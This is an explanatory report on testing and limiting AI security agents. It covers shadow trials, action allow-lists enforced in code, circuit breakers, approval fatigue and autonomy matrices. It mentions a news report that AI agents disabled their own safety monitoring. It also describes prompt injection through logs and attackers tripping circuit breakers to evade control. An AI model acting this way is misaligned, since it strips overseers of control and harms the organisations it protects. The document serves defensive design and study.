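Replaying past incidents is faster and covers attacks that the organization has faced. Salesforce tested its agent this way. Prasetya recommends keeping a set of closed tickets with known verdicts and measuring, separately for each type of alert, the share of attacks that the agent would have closed. A team can include every confirmed attack from several years, which may provide enough cases to assess the agent even on rare types.

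The agent must not see anything that analysts learned later. Closing notes would reveal the answer, and a reputation service that now lists an address as malicious may not have listed it on the day of the attack. Old logs may also be incomplete, and undiscovered incidents cannot be in the set.

Replay and planted attacks raise the proportion of real attacks, so precision looks better than it would be in live use. Suppose a team tests the cautious agent on 100 attacks and 100 harmless alerts. It flags 95 of the attacks and five of the harmless alerts, a precision of 95%. In the live queue, where only one alert in 100 is real, the same agent has a precision of 16%. A team can use these tests to estimate the share of attacks the agent misses, but it should measure wrong isolations on the normal mix of alerts.

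### Settling disagreements

Having a third person settle each disagreement turns an agreement rate into separate counts of the agent's mistakes and the analysts'. This takes little time when agreement is high. At 15 minutes each, the 84 disagreements in UnderDefense's trial would take 21 hours. The company advises customers to study every disagreement, and to ask vendors to describe one that the system got wrong and explain what they changed as a result. Publishing the outcomes of all 84 would be even more useful.

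Mistakes that the agent and the analysts share are much harder to find, because they are among thousands of matching verdicts. If both closed 11,400 of the 12,000 investigations, a reviewer could check 300 of those at random. Finding no attacks would put the share of wrong closures below 1%, but that could still mean over a hundred missed attacks. If there were ten missed attacks, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000 closures to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

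Third reviewers have blind spots too, especially if they trained in the same SOC and search the same logs. For some alerts, the evidence needed to decide no longer exists. A team should record those alerts as unresolved and check whether its conclusion still holds if it counts them all as agent errors.

### Limited live trials and random review

A team can see the disruption an agent causes only once the agent acts. Abnormal AI advises limiting early autonomous actions to predictable, low-impact ones and preparing a way to reverse each one. For laptop isolation, a team could begin with one department during office hours, when users can report problems quickly and someone can reconnect their laptops.

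A randomized trial would give better evidence than simply switching the agent on. When the agent proposes isolating laptops in that department, software could isolate a random half immediately and send the rest to an analyst for approval, as happens now. The team could then compare how many machines the attackers reached and how many hours of work users lost. The laptops that wait for approval would be no worse protected than before the trial. At ten proposals a week, however, collecting 100 in each group would take 20 weeks, and if only a few were real attacks, the trial would measure disruption much better than damage prevented. The results also would not apply to servers or to proposals made at night.

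Short trials suit common events better than rare ones. UnderDefense tries each new detection rule on one customer for 72 hours and measures false positives before extending it to others. Three days may be enough for a rule that fires hundreds of times a day, but an agent that proposes ten laptop isolations a week would propose only about four in that time.

After promotion, analysts stop judging every case, so the comparison ends unless the team keeps reviewing some of them. UnderDefense recommends reviewing a random 10% to 20% of the AI's verdicts each week. At the pace of its 12,000-case trial, that would mean 600 to 1,200 reviews a week, or 50 to 100 hours at five minutes each.

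Random review is good for estimating an error rate but poor at catching a particular attack. With a 10% sample, a missed attack has a one in ten chance of being reviewed. If the agent misses one attack a week, the team has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them within ten weeks, by which time some intruders will have done what they came to do. Reviewing every low-confidence closure and a smaller share of the rest would focus review where mistakes are more likely. The team would then need to adjust for the uneven sampling when calculating the overall error rate.

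In UnderDefense's routine, analysts draw the sample on Monday, engineers change the instructions or detection rules on Wednesday, and the team rescores the same sample on Friday to confirm that the changes worked. The Friday score shows whether the agent now gets those cases right. Because the engineers have just adjusted the agent for those cases, the team needs a fresh sample the following Monday to find out whether it has improved on other cases.

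## Action limits enforced outside the language model

Tests in shadow mode estimate how an agent will behave on cases like the ones it has already seen. The restriction to pre-approved actions must also hold in other cases, including when an attacker tries to mislead the agent. Several recent designs enforce this restriction in ordinary code rather than relying on the model to obey a list of permitted actions in its instructions. The agent investigates and writes a structured request, and the code checks the request against a list of permitted actions, targets and evidence before anything runs.

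### Why the prompt is a poor place for limits

Attackers can plant instructions in the logs that a security agent reads. If the agent is authorized to contain threats, attackers might instruct it to disable a particular employee's account.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why a language model may obey an attacker's instructions. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no firm boundary between its developer's instructions and an attacker's. David C therefore advises developers to constrain a system's actions with safeguards that do not use a language model.

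The same article repeats a rule of thumb that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A security agent can't follow this literally, because it reads log entries that contain text from intruders. Intruders have no right to disable accounts, so the agent would lose that right too and could never contain an attack. A team can get close to the rule by pre-approving only actions whose harm it could tolerate if an attacker had picked the target. Johns Hopkins chose low-regret actions in a similar way.

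Filtering helps against hostile text but still lets too much through. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) disguised 200 hostile prompts as log entries and asked a language model to spot them. The model caught 50 on its own and 189 with filtering software around it, and the filter wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But if every attempt had the same 5.5% chance (11 in 200) of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 13 tries. Most of the prompts came from general collections of harmful requests, so the rate for text written to fool a SOC could be quite different. The filter also raised the median response time from 0.3 seconds to 14 seconds, because it makes extra calls to a language model.

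An agent can also overstep without an attacker's help. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring.

In the SOCpilot experiment, writing the approval rules into the instructions made one of the two models break them far more often. Barbieri and colleagues also ran the models' plans through a rule checker, which removed 466 actions that lacked the required approval. The plans still covered as many of the analysts' recorded actions as before, so the analysts must not have taken any of the removed actions. The test therefore doesn't show how often such a checker would hold up a needed action, but it does show that code can apply the same rules to both models, however each one reacts to its instructions.

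### From report to command

Three of the four SOCpilot researchers also built an experimental system that takes the next step and carries out the permitted actions. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, define each defensive agent with three files. The prompt explains how to investigate. The context file holds local facts, such as which networks the organization trusts and what each machine is for. The manifest sets the agent's authority:

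| Manifest entry | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Trigger class | The kind of alert that starts the agent |
| Action catalog | The actions the agent may request |
| Output schema and required fields | The form of the report and what it must contain |
| Confirmation field | Where the agent states whether it has confirmed an attack |
| Query budget and result cap | How many searches the agent may run and how much each may return |
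| Model backend | Which language model the agent uses |

A security team can review an agent by reading these files, because installing a new agent doesn't require changing the code that enforces the limits, as long as that code already supports the agent's actions.

When an alert fires, a program called the dispatcher starts the matching agent, which searches the network's records through a restricted interface. The agent then writes a report that names an action and a target. The dispatcher checks the report, and if it passes, a separate component carries out the action. The agent cannot access that component directly.

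Let *A* be the set of actions in the manifest and *E* the set of machines and addresses that appeared in the agent's search results. A report passes if

(the required fields are complete and valid) ∧ (action ∈ *A*) ∧ (targets ⊆ *E*).

The last condition would catch a target that the model invented, like the web address that appeared in none of the university agent's searches, but not one that an attacker planted. If an intruder writes the payroll provider's address into a log and the agent reads that log, the address is in *E*, so the dispatcher would still need a list of addresses that the agent may never block. In the prototype, the dispatcher enforced only the first two conditions, and the researchers checked the third after each run.

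Koutidis and colleagues restrict the model further by not letting it write commands. It picks one of six intents, such as blocking an address or disabling a user, and supplies a detail such as the address. A management server checks the detail's format, inserts it into a prewritten command and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters. An attacker who fools the model can still influence the action and its target, but cannot insert their own command. The format check would not stop the model from blocking a legitimate address, such as the payroll provider's, because it only checks that the address is correctly formatted.

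### Eighteen attacks on a test network

PocketAgents tested two agents on a small emulated company network. One looked for infected machines contacting an attacker's server, and the other for data theft. The attack imitated the DarkSide ransomware group. It scanned the network, moved between machines, connected to the attacker's server and copied files out. Each agent could request only network blocks. Each agent ran three times with each of three language models.

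| Outcome | Server-contact agent | Data-theft agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid report, and the system blocked the attacker's server | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Malformed report, which the dispatcher rejected | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Valid report that did not confirm an attack | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every trial contained a real attack that had already raised an alert. In 13 of the 18 trials (72%), the alert led to a permitted block of the attacker's server, and the attack then stopped at the first machine with no files stolen. The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

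No alert led to a wrong block, but the agents had little opportunity to make one. The test repeated the same attack and included no trials without an attack, so it can't show how often the agents would interrupt ordinary work. Even if the 13 blocks were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of blocks aimed at the wrong target would be about 21%.

The four rejected reports failed because of their form, and none of the agents requested a forbidden action. The experiment therefore measured a drawback of the boundary but did not test its main benefit, which is blocking forbidden actions. In one rejected run, the model wrote eight properly formed reports earlier in the run but left the report out of its final answer, so the dispatcher did nothing. If the dispatcher had accepted the last of those eight, it might have acted on a conclusion the agent had since abandoned. A team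 could have the dispatcher ask once for a corrected report, which would add a few seconds. GPT-5.2, which performed best, wrote a valid report and stopped the attack in all six of its trials, so format errors may matter less with newer models.

One successful run shows why it matters how precisely an agent can specify a target. An infected web server was sending the organization's own monitoring data to port 9200 at an address, while a program using the name of a genuine monitoring tool, "splunkd", was contacting the attacker on port 8888 at the same address. The agent specified both the address and the port, so the block stopped only the malicious traffic. If the manifest had let the agent specify only an address, it would have had to choose between leaving the attacker connected and cutting off monitoring.

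Barbieri and colleagues did not test PocketAgents against attacker-written instructions. They also assumed that the attacker could not change the manifest or the checking code. For that assumption to hold, a SOC would have to keep those files where neither the agent nor an intruder on an ordinary machine can edit them.

### Tiers, a simulation and a human gate

PocketAgents either runs an action or rejects it. SENTINEL-RL, an experimental system from Indiana University, adds the possibility of asking a person. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, sort its actions into three tiers:

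| Tier | Examples | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| 1: read-only | Searching logs, querying security tools | Nothing |
| 2: reversible | Quarantining an inbox | A second agent, the critic, checks the evidence |
| 3: irreversible or high-stakes | Disconnecting a machine, shutting down part of the network | A person approves |

A smaller model, not a language model, decides how the investigation proceeds. It was trained by trial and error on a map of which machines log in to which, and it chooses among four kinds of search and a final verdict. Code prevents it from giving a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources. One language model then explains the result to the analyst, and another, the critic, reviews it.

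The paper is inconsistent about tier 2. Where it describes the tiers, reversible containment runs automatically once the critic agrees, which would make tier 2 a pre-approved action set. But where it describes the architecture, a human has to click before any change to the infrastructure, which would make tier 2 approval mode.

Disconnecting a machine is also an odd fit for the irreversible tier, since an operator can reconnect it. The placement makes sense if the tier is about harm, because reconnecting a server doesn't recover the hours it was offline. Impact is a better criterion than reversibility, because disconnecting a hospital's main server can do far more damage than permanently deleting a phishing email, even though the server can be reconnected. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) uses impact when it recommends human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions".

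Before any containment action, SENTINEL-RL is supposed to test it on a simplified copy of the network. The simulation might show that isolating a machine would remove the network's only DNS server. The agent also has to write a script that reverses the action. Both precautions are sensible, but the published measurements don't cover either. The copy can reveal only the dependencies it contains, and a payroll job that runs once a month is easy to leave out. Letting the agent write reversal scripts also brings back the risk of free-form commands, which a prewritten reversal for each permitted action would avoid.

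Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.33 seconds for the whole cycle. According to the abstract, that time includes human approval. But the detailed breakdown ends when the recommendation reaches the analyst's screen, so it leaves out the simulation, the analyst's decision and the containment. In the earlier example of the sleeping analyst, hours of waiting would follow those six seconds.

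Raising the alert took 2.31 of the 6.33 seconds, mostly because of the test's setup. The system raises an alert when one machine makes 25 logins within ten seconds, and the test supplied ten a second, so the 25th arrived about 2.4 seconds after the first. An intruder who made two logins a second would never reach the threshold. Writing the explanation for the analyst took another 3.78 seconds, and the critic's check took 0.07. That seems very short for a language model to review a case, so the check before automatic containment in tier 2 may be quite shallow.

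On recorded logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the system's attack verdicts were correct, and it found 87% of the staged attacks. Because the logins were recorded, the test could measure only detection, not containment.

### Disabling a user account

Rules for a single action class show how much a team has to specify. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a public runbook for AI agents and SOAR platforms, sets conditions for isolating a computer, blocking an address and disabling a user account. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* reports no results from using them. For accounts, it requires the following:

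- **Evidence:** several high-confidence alerts about the account, such as failed logins followed by a success from an unusual place, or malicious activity under the user's name. The user's behavior must also differ from its normal pattern, if the team has recorded one.
- **Exclusions:** the account must not be on the list of critical service accounts, which programs use to run things such as backups, unless it meets separate override criteria. Accounts on a "do not disable" list for executives need approval from senior analysts or management.
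- **Notice:** the software records the reason in the case and notifies the IT help desk and security management.
- **Approval:** a person must approve the action if the account has administrator privileges.
- **Confirmation:** the software checks the directory to see that the account is disabled and, if possible, tries to log in. If either check fails, it escalates to an analyst.
- **Reversal:** an administrator or an automated step can re-enable the account.

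In a hypothetical case, someone signs in to a purchasing clerk's account at 3:12 a.m., after 14 failed attempts, from a country where the clerk has never worked. The clerk normally signs in from one city on weekdays. Six minutes later, security software finds a password-stealing program running under the same account. The agent submits a request to disable the account. The checking code finds two high-confidence alerts and unusual behavior, and it confirms that the clerk is on neither list and has no administrator rights. The code then sends the notices, disables the account and verifies that the change took effect.

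At 3:40 a sales director signs in from Singapore, 40 minutes after signing in from Leeds. This raises an impossible-travel alert, and the agent again asks to disable the account. The request fails because there is only one alert. Even with a second alert, disabling the account would need management approval because the director is on the executives' list. An analyst takes over and finds that the director had turned on a VPN that routes traffic through Singapore.

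The team must define some of the runbook's terms before code can enforce them. If "multiple" alerts means two, a single harmless event could meet the requirement. For example, an employee who mistypes a password at a hotel and then gets it right could set off both the failed-login alert and the impossible-travel alert. Requiring alerts from two different kinds of sensor, much like SENTINEL-RL's two-source rule, would block that request and still allow the one about the clerk.

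The code also has to look up the facts itself. If it accepts the agent's report of "three alerts, not an administrator" without checking, a deceived model can still get any account disabled. The code should get the number of alerts from the alert database, and administrator status from the directory at the moment of the action. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns about systems that check permissions only at startup and about incomplete or outdated allow lists. Exclusion lists also go out of date. The runbook recommends reviewing its criteria every quarter, so an executive who joins in the first week could go almost three months without protection.

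Two other gaps could let an intruder stay. The runbook sets no deadline for approving action on an administrator's account, so the team still has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Disabling an account may also leave existing sessions open. The confirmation step tests only whether a new login fails, so it could pass while the intruder keeps working in an old session. A safer runbook would also end the account's sessions and check that they had closed.

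### Attacks that the list did not foresee

Fixed conditions work only for attacks that someone anticipated. An intruder who steals the clerk's open session and reads email might trigger only one weak alert, and the code would then stop the agent from disabling the account, however good the agent's reasoning was.

In two experiments, *BlueSTAR* (2026) compares a fixed-rule responder with a language model receiving the same detections. In one, the attack's traces also appeared during normal operations, so no single threshold could safely separate the two. The fixed-rule responder took no action and lost all five pieces of protected data, while the language model lost none. In the other, an attacker returned three times. Each time, the fixed-rule responder ended the session, but the attacker still reached another machine. The language model kept a record of its earlier actions, detected from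 that record that ending the session hadn't worked, and blocked the third attempt.

These results favor letting a model judge ambiguous evidence, but they don't show that it needs an unlimited choice of actions. A team could let the agent decide whether a pattern of weak signals is suspicious but still restrict it to ending sessions on ordinary employees' accounts. The team could keep the fixed evidence requirements for disabling accounts, where a mistake does more harm.

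Limits on the actions themselves can also make an agent less effective. An agent that can only block network addresses can't do much about an intruder who uses a stolen password from a new address every hour. PocketAgents has a separate outcome for reports that request an action outside the manifest. No report did so in the 18 trials, but in regular use a log of these requests could show a team which actions its agents lack. If an agent asked to end sessions in 30 cases and analysts agreed with 28, the team would have a reason to test that action next.

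The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance is stricter than any of these designs because it limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Disabling an employee's account at night could arguably qualify if the help desk can restore it quickly, but disabling an administrator's would not.

### Too many permitted actions

An action that is acceptable once can be very harmful when repeated many times. Suppose a faulty detector update at midnight makes 600 employees' accounts look compromised. Each request to disable an account could pass the checks, and none of those employees could log in the next morning. If the code disabled no more than five accounts an hour, only 40 employees would be locked out by 8 a.m.

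Koutidis and colleagues use two limits of this kind. A batch ceiling caps the number of actions in each processing cycle, and a cooldown prevents the same rule from acting on the same target again too soon. The cooldown wouldn't stop the midnight failure, because each account is a different target. The batch ceiling might not stop it either if cycles are short, since ten actions every 30 seconds still allows 1,200 an hour. A team therefore also needs a separate limit for each action class over a longer period.

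A rate limit can also protect an attacker. If an intruder really has stolen 60 passwords, disabling the affected accounts at five an hour would take 12 hours. The system should therefore call someone as soon as the agent reaches the limit, even at night, so that they can stop a malfunction or raise the limit during a real attack. Microsoft's ten-device rule brings in a person for a similar reason.

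A few actions can do harm together even if they stay far below any rate limit. An agent might isolate one of two identical payment servers, which customers would hardly notice, and isolate the other an hour later, stopping payments. Both requests could pass the same checks. The joint guidance warns that agents may chain actions in sequences nobody anticipated and turn small errors into major failures. To prevent this one, the code has to check the current state of the network and refuse to isolate the last working server in a group.

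The order of actions can matter as well. The SOCpilot checker requires evidence to be collected from a machine before it is restored. If a plan contains only the restoration, the checker adds the collection step and removes the restoration unless it has approval. A checker that evaluated each action separately could approve both steps and still let the agent destroy the evidence by restoring the machine first.

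## Promotion and demotion of agents in Microsoft's Azure network

A list of permitted actions stays the same until somebody edits it, however well or badly the agent has used it. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) is a rare public account of a production system in which an agent's record can widen or reduce its authority. Malik works for Microsoft Azure Networking and identifies the network only as a major cloud provider's, so it is presumably Azure's. The system repairs faults in routers, switches and similar equipment and does not face an attacker, so a SOC can copy only parts of it.

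Four agents share the work. The first classifies the incident and decides whether the system should handle it. The second finds the likely cause and plans a repair, and the third carries it out. The fourth tests the equipment afterwards, watches it for a set period in case the fault returns, and reverses the repair if a test fails.

### Five levels and five measures

Each category of incident has its own level of authority, much as a SOC might grant authority by action class.

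| Level | What the agent may do | Closest arrangement in a SOC |
|---|---|---|
| 0: advisory | Suggest an action for a person to carry out | Recommend-only mode |
| 1: supervised | Act once a person has approved | Approval mode |
| 2: monitored | Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards | Pre-approved actions with later review |
| 3: autonomous | Act with no human involvement in approved categories | Pre-approved action set |
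| 4: self-improving | Also refine its own procedures | An agent that edits its own instructions |

Level 4 fits awkwardly with the others, because an agent that rewrites its procedures is no longer quite the agent that earned the promotion.

Malik lists five measures for promotion:

- **Success rate:** the share of incidents resolved correctly without human intervention.
- **Time to resolution:** the average time from the start of an incident to a verified repair.
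- **False positive rate:** the share of actions that were wrong or unnecessary.
- **Rollback frequency:** how often the system automatically reverses a repair.
- **Override rate:** how often people overrule the agent.

A category moves up only if all five metrics stay within their thresholds for a minimum period, so an agent can't make up for needless repairs by being fast.

Some of these measures don't work at every level. At level 1 a person approves every action, so no incident is resolved "without human intervention" unless the team decides that a simple approval doesn't count as intervention. At level 3 nobody is involved, so there are almost no overrides, even if the agent performs badly.

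The rollback rate is also ambiguous, since a low rate may mean that the repairs work or that the tests fail to catch bad ones. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, give the example of 40 hypothetical changes, half of them harmful. If the system reverses 18 of the harmful changes and two of the healthy ones, its rollback rate is 50%, which looks bad even though it caught 90% of the harmful changes. They recommend reporting results for harmful and healthy changes separately.

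### One kind of fault, up a level and back down

Suppose the agent repairs faulty transceivers, the plug-in parts that connect a router to an optical cable. It moves traffic to another link, resets the part, tests it and moves the traffic back. The category is at level 1, and an approval without changes doesn't count as intervention. The fault and the numbers in this example are invented, because Malik does not publish the real thresholds.

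| Measure | Threshold | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | At least 90% | 92% | 96% |
| Average time to resolution | At most 30 minutes | 22 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Wrong or needless actions | At most 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Rollbacks | At most 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Overrides | At most 2% | 5% | 1% |

After the first 60 days, the category stays at level 1 because engineers overruled the agent too often. When they refused a reset, it was usually because the backup link was down for maintenance, so the team gives the agent the maintenance calendar. In the next 60 days, the category passes all five measures and moves to level 2.

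Three weeks later, the manufacturer updates the transceivers' software, and some no longer restart properly after a reset. Three of the next eight repairs fail their tests. Each category in Malik's system has a *circuit breaker*, a rule that lowers the agent's level when the failure rate passes a threshold within a set time. Here the rule is three failures in the latest 20 repairs, so the category drops back to level 1 and engineers approve each reset again. Other categories keep their levels.

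Two other mechanisms can reduce authority. If failures rise across all categories, a global circuit breaker can return the whole system to only giving advice. A pattern of human overrides triggers a review, which may lead to demotion.

A breaker's threshold has to balance false trips against missed increases in the failure rate. A breaker that trips at three failures in a batch of 20 repairs will trip by chance about once in 1,000 batches if the agent normally fails 1% of repairs, and about once in 13 if it normally fails 5%. If the failure rate jumps to 30%, the breaker will trip within 20 repairs about 96% of the time.

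If the software update had instead made healthy transceivers report a problem, the breaker would have missed the fault. The agent would have reset the transceivers, and each would have passed its test afterwards. The engineers reviewing the repairs would have had to notice that the resets were unnecessary.

### The reported results

According to Malik, the system by itself resolved more than 90% of incidents where the type of fault was well understood. It made a needless repair in less than 5% of cases, none of which visibly affected customers.

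A companion paper, *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), describes the stages of the work, which took about 18 months. The team spent three months standardizing its existing rules, four introducing AI recommendations, five gradually granting authority and six extending that authority from 12 categories of incident to 47. The system resolved 96.6% of "qualified" incidents on its own, and the average time to resolution fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes. Autonomous actions caused no incidents in the two most severe classes.

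The network had about 3,000 incidents a day at the start, but Malik does not state how many qualified. If 1,000 did, the agents resolved 966 a day, or about a third of all incidents. One of the agents decides which incidents the system should handle, so it could raise the success rate by passing difficult cases to people. The gain in speed is probably real but overstated, since the five-minute figure covers only incidents the agents could finish alone.

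At 966 repairs a day, a needless-repair rate just under 5% would mean up to 48 needless repairs daily. A large network can absorb that because the system checks for enough spare equipment before it takes a device out of service. Needless isolation of laptops by a security agent would be harder to absorb, because few employees have a spare.

Neither paper gives the promotion thresholds, the number of incidents behind the percentages, the time each category spent at each level, or the results of any outside check. The companion paper sets numerical targets for earlier stages of automation, such as automated tests for over 70% of scripts. For the step to autonomy it lists only "measurable trust accumulation" and similar conditions, although a wrong decision at this step could do the most harm.

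This lack of an outside check is common in the field. Bilal and colleagues examined 13 operational systems built on language models and found none that demonstrated broad autonomous control with independent assurance. They also want claims about rare events to state how many times the event could have occurred.

### Who may raise or lower a level

People evidently had a say in promotion, although Malik describes it as automatic. The agent's recommendations had been 94% accurate before it received authority to act, yet Malik reports that the main difficulty was still winning the organization's approval. Malik attributes such resistance partly to managers treating human errors as lessons and AI errors as system failures. That may be unfair, but a manager could also reasonably ask what the other 6% of recommendations would have done to the network.

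Other designs make authority easier to lose than to gain. In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a proposal for running business agents, ordinary code may lower an agent's level for a particular skill after a severe failure, but only a person may raise it. *Soei* (2026) proposes automatic demotion for coding agents when a measure passes its threshold, for example because a new model performs worse on saved test cases.

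*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a more detailed promotion rule. A reviewer corrects the agent's work, and the system calculates the share of outputs that needed correction in each batch. The agent qualifies for more authority if that share is below a limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the team has a validated way to score quality, enough outputs must also reach a passing score. A person must then authorize the promotion. Demotion needs no authorization, and an agent that loses a level must meet the same conditions again to regain it. Malik does not explain how a demoted category can be promoted again.

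Because the rule as written requires improvement, it would never promote an agent that needed no corrections in either batch. Weber and Taneja's small pilot measured the quality of written answers and did not test promotion or demotion.

Anthropic has published demotion thresholds for Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a separate classifier, rather than the user, checks each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. The rule is based on the number of blocked actions, so nobody has to work out what harm they would have done. A SOC could likewise demote an agent whose requests the checking code keeps rejecting.

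Demotion works only if people can take the work back. Azure's engineers recovered 40% of their on-call time for other projects, but a global breaker would return every incident to them at once. Bilal and colleagues recommend regular manual exercises, because engineers may lose the skill to diagnose faults that agents normally handle.

### What a low override rate can hide

If engineers overrule 5% of an agent's proposals one month and 1% a few months later, the agent may have improved, but the engineers may also have stopped reading the proposals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this inattention approval fatigue.

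Anthropic tested how well people review approval requests by having 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

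The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the decline was measured across different people, not within one person's session. Even so, a 5% catch rate is so low that it would still be a problem after a large correction.

If reviewers caught an agent's mistakes at these rates, an override threshold would be almost meaningless. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 17% of the mistakes will overrule it 17 times, an override rate of 0.85%. If they tire and catch only 5%, the rate falls to 0.25%. The agent passes the hypothetical 2% threshold in both cases, although 5% of its proposals are wrong.

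Weber and Taneja's rule has the same weakness, which they acknowledge. If an agent always gets 10% of its outputs wrong, and the reviewer's catch rate drops from 90% to 30%, the correction rate falls from 9% to 3%. This fall would count as the improvement the rule requires. They therefore advise teams to plant occasional errors to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

Planted errors also allow a rough correction. Let *o* be the share of real proposals that reviewers overrule, and *r* the share of planted errors that they catch. If they overrule only proposals that are wrong, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the agent's error rate is about

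*o* / *r*.

If reviewers overrule 2% of real proposals and catch 40% of planted errors, about 5% of the real proposals are wrong. A planted request to disable an account must have no effect if an analyst approves it.

People's behavior as they gain experience is more encouraging than the test suggests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

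That is plausible, but an interruption isn't always a correction. People also stopped Claude Code because it was slow or had given them enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may set it harder tasks, and those who distrusted it may have quit before reaching 750 sessions. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check, since a programmer can run the code before releasing it.

Security analysts have less chance to supervise an agent by interrupting it. A programmer can stop a coding agent halfway through a long task, but in the QNET attack Defender took only 12 seconds to isolate the computer. An analyst could have reversed the isolation afterwards but would hardly have had time to interrupt it.

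Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission but rejected 39% of plans. Some of those rejections were surely matters of preference, but an analyst might still examine one proposed response to an incident more closely than six separate requests to block, isolate and disable things. A SOC that uses overrides as evidence should also record changes, refusals and emergency bypasses separately, as Bilal and colleagues advise, because changing the target of an isolation points to a different error than refusing the isolation.

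### Applying the system to containment

A repaired router is fairly easy to test by checking whether it carries traffic properly. A security agent can likewise confirm that it has isolated a laptop, but that doesn't show whether the laptop needed isolating. If no malicious activity follows, the agent may have cut off an intruder, or there may never have been one. An agent that isolated only healthy laptops could therefore have a perfect success rate and no automatic rollbacks.

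Networks have a milder version of this problem, since some faults clear up without a repair. Bilal and colleagues suggest comparing an action with a replay of the same incident in which the agent does nothing. A team can replay a simulated network fault, but a human intruder won't repeat an attack, so a SOC usually has to rely on an analyst's later investigation.

The delay weakens the circuit breaker. If analysts take three days to decide whether an isolation was justified, a breaker that counts confirmed mistakes within 24 hours will never trip. Low volume slows it further. At ten isolations a week, the 20 cases in the transceiver example would take two weeks to accumulate. Low volume also limits the sample size for the promotion decision. A SOC could use faster but less reliable signals, such as calls to the help desk or an unusual number of isolations in an hour.

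None of Malik's five measures counts faults that the system failed to detect. Customers will probably report a broken network connection, but an intruder has good reason to stay hidden. A team would need to add missed attacks as a sixth measure before promoting a security agent. This matters most at level 3, where nobody routinely reviews the agent's decisions and the agent keeps its authority until something visibly goes wrong, unless that authority expires on a set date.

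An attacker could also trip the breaker deliberately. They might make harmless computers look infected, causing enough wrongful isolations to return the agent to approval mode, and then start the real attack at night, when nobody is there to approve the agent's actions. A global breaker would be a more attractive target, because failures in a few categories could disable automatic containment everywhere.

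An unnecessary demotion mainly slows repairs in Azure's network, but in a SOC it may leave an intruder connected, so the breaker should page someone immediately. The team could also have the agent fall back to a milder automatic action where one would help, such as ending a user's sessions instead of disabling the account.

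## Written grants of authority that expire

A circuit breaker can lower an agent's authority within minutes, but it does not record who granted that authority, on what evidence, or when someone should reconsider it. Without a record, a team has to piece this information together from product settings, runbooks and people's memories. In August 2026 Lenny Zeltser, a security specialist known for the malware-analysis toolkit REMnux, proposed keeping these decisions in one table, the Security Autonomy Matrix, in which every grant has an owner and an expiry date.

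### One row per workflow

The matrix has a row for each security workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may take each kind of action, who is accountable for the results, where a person can approve or stop an action, what harm could still happen, and which events and date will trigger a review of these decisions.

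Zeltser distinguishes authority from autonomy. Authority is what the agent may do, and autonomy is how independently it may do it. Two agents may both have authority to delete email, but one has to wait for approval each time and the other doesn't. Zeltser's summary for SANS, a security training organization, describes five levels of autonomy:

| Level | Who does what | Closest arrangement in a SOC |
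|---|---|---|
| 0: manual | A person does all the work | No agent |
| 1: advisory | The agent recommends, and a person acts | Recommend-only mode |
| 2: supervised | The agent acts once a person has approved | Approval mode |
| 3: conditional | The agent acts within set limits, and a person handles exceptions | Pre-approved action set |
| 4: independent | The agent acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards | Pre-approved actions with later review |

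Zeltser considers the step from level 2 to level 3 the biggest increase in authority, because the agent no longer needs approval for each action. No level corresponds to shadow mode, so a team that wants evidence from a shadow-mode test has to plan one separately.

An agent can have a different level for each of five classes of action: read, write, send, spend and delete. A change is a write if the agent could reverse it in the same system without a saved copy, and a delete if it could not. Isolating a computer is a write because the agent can reconnect it. Quarantining a file is a delete because restoring it depends on a stored copy that the security product will eventually discard.

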